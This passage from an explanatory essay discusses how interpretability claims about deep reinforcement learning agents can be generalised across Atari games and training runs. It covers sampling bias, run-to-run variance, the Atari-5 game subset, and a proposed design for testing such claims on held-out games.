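A similar calculation applies to runs. There is no fixed list of possible runs, so if a trait appears in a share p of them, the chance of seeing it in all n runs sampled is pⁿ. Seeing a trait in three out of three runs is compatible with it appearing in only 37% of runs. The figure is 55% for five out of five and 74% for ten out of ten. Extra runs can't make up for missing games, because five runs on each of three games produce 15 agents but still sample only three games.

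### Why hand selection removes the guarantee

The calculation assumes that every set of three games was equally likely to be chosen. If a researcher picks three games because the trait shows up clearly in them, the chance of finding it in all three is 100%, however rare it is in the other games. The result then shows only that at least three of the 55 games have the trait.

This can happen even if the researcher isn't looking for the trait. Suppose object-tracking filters develop only in the 15 games with the simplest screens. A random draw of three games would find them in all three less than 2% of the time, but a researcher who chooses simple games to get readable pictures would find them every time.

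The same problem affects the Atari Zoo's 13-game subset. Most of its games were chosen for how well or badly ES played them, so 13 successes out of 13 would not justify a lower limit of 45. The problem also affects choices within a game. A researcher who examines hundreds of filters and publishes the clearest one has shown that the network contains such a filter, but not that typical filters look like it.

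### Separating the game from everything else

Two studies of the same game can disagree because they used different algorithms, architectures, runs or checkpoints (saved copies of the agent), or because one agent plays better. To test the effect of one of these factors, researchers have to keep the others the same. In the tests on altered games, for example, IMPALA differed from the value-based agents in both algorithm and network, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from each.

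The choice of checkpoint can affect a result more than the choice of algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of scoring agents that had trained for only 100,000 steps. One used performance at the end of training, and the other took the maximum over several evaluations. Switching between them changed the scores by more than the actual difference between the algorithms.

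Training length also matters. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) trained seven value-based algorithms for 100,000 steps. Dueling, an algorithm from 2016, had a median score of 0.23 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. IQN, a newer algorithm that outperforms it after long training, scored 0.05. Korkmaz argues that networks that learn a whole distribution of returns, as IQN does, need more data before the extra detail helps. Similarly, a finding about what DQN or IQN represents after a short training run may not hold for the fully trained agent.

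Agents with the same algorithm and network may still have been trained under different rules. By default, the software libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium end an episode only when the game is over, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it when the agent loses a life. Two researchers who both report using default settings may therefore have trained their agents on different tasks. Castro found that this difference can greatly change DQN's score.

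Differences in score are harder to control for. Comparing checkpoints with equal scores can pair a half-trained agent with a finished one, as in the Atari Zoo. Researchers can instead show all the agents the same screens, but some agents may not have encountered similar screens in training.

### How much runs differ

In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained three policy-gradient algorithms (A2C, PPO and ACKTR) on five Atari games, with ten training runs each. Every trained agent then played its game 100 times. In some cases, all ten agents had similar spreads of scores, so most of the variation was between playthroughs by the same agent. In Space Invaders, the pooled scores of all ten agents formed two separate groups.

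A single agent could also have two typical scores. A2C agents playing Q\*bert averaged 2,425 points but rarely scored near that, because most of their games ended well above or below it. ACKTR and PPO agents didn't show this pattern in Q\*bert, so the game alone can't explain it. Someone interpreting an agent from a few recorded episodes may therefore see only one of its two ways of playing.

Clary and colleagues also warn against choosing the best of several agents and reporting the score used to select it. The highest score is partly luck, so it overstates how well the agent will do next time, and the bias grows with the number of agents compared. The same bias can arise when a researcher picks the agent with the most readable features. Testing those features on new episodes shows whether they were partly luck, but finding out whether other agents have them requires training new agents.

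More recent measurements used far more runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games, with 100 runs per algorithm and game. They measured variation as

(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score).

Over the last 500,000 training steps, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles averaged 8%, 21% and 32% for DQN and 61%, 72% and 82% for Rainbow. Rainbow played much better than DQN but was hardly more consistent. The gap between a near-worst and a near-best run was 21 percentage points for Rainbow and 24 for DQN, compared with at most 5 for the image classifiers that Tanaka and Mahmood trained for comparison.

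Published results often hide this variation because they report the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs. The standard error measures how precisely a study has estimated the average. With 100 runs, it is a tenth of the standard deviation, even if the runs differ greatly. The standard deviation can also mislead. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, yet the range within one standard deviation of the mean excluded the failures. At that failure rate, three random runs would have a 34% chance of including no failures.

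Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to compare algorithms reliably. They trained five algorithms on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs each, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from these runs and recomputed the median score. Papers typically used three to ten runs, but the median was still uncertain with 50. They recommend reporting a range of plausible values, found by repeatedly resampling the runs within each game. This range reflects chance differences between training runs but not the choice of games, because every resample uses the same 26 games.

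Scores may vary more between runs than some network features do. Guo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.92 between saliency maps from different PPO runs, and all five of Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban networks had planning channels. Behaviour can differ even when the networks have much in common. McGrath and colleagues' AlphaZero runs, for example, preferred different replies in a standard chess opening. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats each of 20 agents, from five runs of each of four value-based algorithms, as having its own style of play, and tests whether a measure of behaviour can tell them apart in seven Atari games. The number of runs a study needs therefore depends on what it measures, and score variation is only a rough guide.

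### Five games that predict the median score

Aitchison and colleagues estimate that training Rainbow once on each of the full suite's 57 games takes 13,680 GPU hours and costs between about $10,700 and $35,800. So they looked for a small set of games that would give nearly the same result.

*Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games* uses published scores for 62 algorithms, each with results on at least 40 games. It rescales the scores so that random play is 0 and a human player is 100, then takes logarithms so that games with enormous scores do not dominate. For every possible set of five games, almost four million sets, it fits a linear regression that predicts an algorithm's median score on the full suite from its scores on those five. The best set, judged on algorithms left out of the fitting, was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert.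 Its predictions are typically within about 10% of the true median.

The seven traditional games from the 2013 DQN paper did much worse, with an error of about 39%, compared with 27% for Name This Game alone. Pong has almost no predictive value because most algorithms reach its maximum score. But when Aitchison and colleagues applied the five-game set to a paper that wasn't in their data, it underestimated the median scores of all four algorithms by 13% to 26% and reversed the order of two. The five-game set also predicts scores poorly in games where rewards are hard to find.

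A set of games that predicts scores may not represent what agents learn. The regression selects games in which algorithms that do well overall also do well, using only their scores and not how they achieve them. It treats two Pong agents that both win 21 to 0 the same, even if one follows the ball and the other follows the opponent. It also excludes Pong for this reason, although Pong offers one of the clearest examples of a shortcut. Games with similar scores may still require different features.

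Researchers could adapt the method by replacing scores with a measure of the network, such as how well a probe can locate the player's character. They would first have to collect that measure for many algorithms on nearly all the games, which is the broad survey that the smaller set of games was meant to replace. Later studies could still use the smaller set to save time.

### Is the whole suite too narrow?

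Even a result that holds in all 55 games may not hold outside Atari. Bellemare and colleagues chose their 50 test games more carefully than most researchers do. They started with 381 titles listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page, offered a single-player mode and worked in the emulator, leaving out prototypes and adult-themed games. They then drew 50 at random. Because the draw was random, researchers can generalise from the 50 games to those 123, but requiring a Wikipedia page probably favours well-known titles, and the console had more than 500 games.

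Castro defends the suite as diverse and relatively free of researchers' biases, because professional designers made the games to entertain people, not to test algorithms. Aitchison and colleagues agree that the games span several genres but found that scores on many games are closely related. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, both maze games with similar rules, had the strongest correlation, so testing a trait in both adds less evidence than testing it in two unrelated games. Skiing, which gives its whole score at the end, correlated negatively with both, so an agent's success in maze games may be weak evidence of how it handles delayed rewards.

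Smaller selections from the suite can carry further biases. Korkmaz criticises the Atari 100k benchmark, the 26-game set that Agarwal and colleagues used, because its creators chose games on which either their own algorithm or Rainbow did well. In Castro's experiments, the ranking of DQN and Rainbow changed with the subset of games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports that its main result, an average score, changes by 21 percentage points when it uses 56 games instead of the 49 for which all its competitors had published scores. Adding a few games could also change how common an internal trait appears to be.

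Procgen and board games differ from Atari in ways that matter for interpretation. Procgen's games generate new levels, while Atari games have fixed ones. Hilton and colleagues found a link in CoinRun between varied levels and readable features. If this link holds generally, Atari may be a poor place to look for such features. However, reinforcement-learning researchers designed Procgen for their own purposes, which is the kind of bias Castro wants to avoid.

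In board games, the agent receives the exact state, whereas an Atari agent may have to find a flickering ball among pixels. Researchers can also precisely define board-game concepts such as a bridge in Hex. The similar patterns in Hex and chess both came from AlphaZero, which learns from search, unlike any of the Atari agents in the table above. Agreement between board games therefore can't replace a test on Atari, or vice versa.

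### What one game can establish

A study of a few games can refute a universal claim, because one counterexample is enough. The exception in Tennis, for example, would disprove the claim that training with PPO always makes a game's state harder to read from the network, provided the measurement is sound. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel in Breakout, the saliency changed, which counted against the idea that agents always learn a general concept of tunnels but didn't show that such concepts are rare.

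One example is also enough to show that something is possible. The Sokoban work shows that an agent trained without a separate world model can store and revise a plan, whether or not other agents do. Small sets of games are also well suited to developing new methods, such as Atrey and colleagues' tests of saliency claims, which other researchers can apply elsewhere.

Causal studies are also hard to extend. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected 96 channels by hand before they could predict what an edit would do. Repeating that work in 55 games would take years, and a shallow survey of all of them might not have revealed the agent's plan. A detailed study of one agent is misleading only when its authors or readers generalise the findings to agents in general, to DQN or to deep reinforcement learning as a whole.

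### A workable design

In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues proposed tuning a method on a few games, then testing it once on games that played no part in its development. Castro notes that this practice has become less common and recommends separate sets for tuning and evaluation. Interpretability researchers could adopt the procedure almost unchanged to test claims about internal features.

To test the claim that DQN agents develop a filter that follows the player's character, a researcher first defines the set of games the claim covers. The 22 games that Anand and colleagues labelled are a natural choice, because the labels include at least one coordinate of the player's character in every game. Any conclusion will then be about those 22 games. Before looking at any filters, the researcher also decides how to treat agents that never learned to play, for example by requiring a minimum score.

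Next, the researcher explores five of the games freely, and can watch videos, try several layers and discard measures that don't work. Because of these choices, successes in the five games don't count as evidence for the general claim.

The researcher then writes down a precise hypothesis, for example that in at least four of five runs, some third-layer filter's strongest activation follows the character's true position with a correlation above 0.8, and that no filter in the untrained network does so. The computer has to pick the filter on one set of episodes and measure the correlation on another, because the best of 64 filters will look good partly by chance. Publishing this plan in advance would let others check that the researcher didn't adjust the threshold later.

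The researcher can test the hypothesis on the remaining 17 games. If the measurement is automatic, the researcher can run it on all of them and needs no sampling calculation for the games. If it is too slow for that, the researcher can draw games at random. If eight randomly drawn games all support the hypothesis, the researcher can conclude at the 5% level that at least 13 of the 17 do, by the same calculation as before. Dopamine already provides trained agents for this example, with five DQN runs per game, but extending the claim to policy-gradient or evolutionary agents would probably require new training.

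The researcher can then run more demanding causal tests in a random sample of the games where the filter appeared. In each game, the researcher would silence the filter, silence a similar filter as a control, and check whether the agent steers worse. Finding the expected effect in all of three randomly chosen games would be modest evidence about the others, but better evidence than the same result in Pong, Breakout and Seaquest. The researcher should also examine some games where the filter didn't appear, to see whether those agents track the character in another way.

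The results should list every game and every run, including failures, as Castro recommends for scores. An average would hide whether a moderate result came from a weak effect everywhere or a strong effect in half the games. Researchers who run a significance test for each game need to correct for the number of tests, since 55 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average. Published per-game results would let other researchers look for what the exceptions have in common, such as moving backgrounds or rare rewards, and test that explanation on games nobody has used yet.
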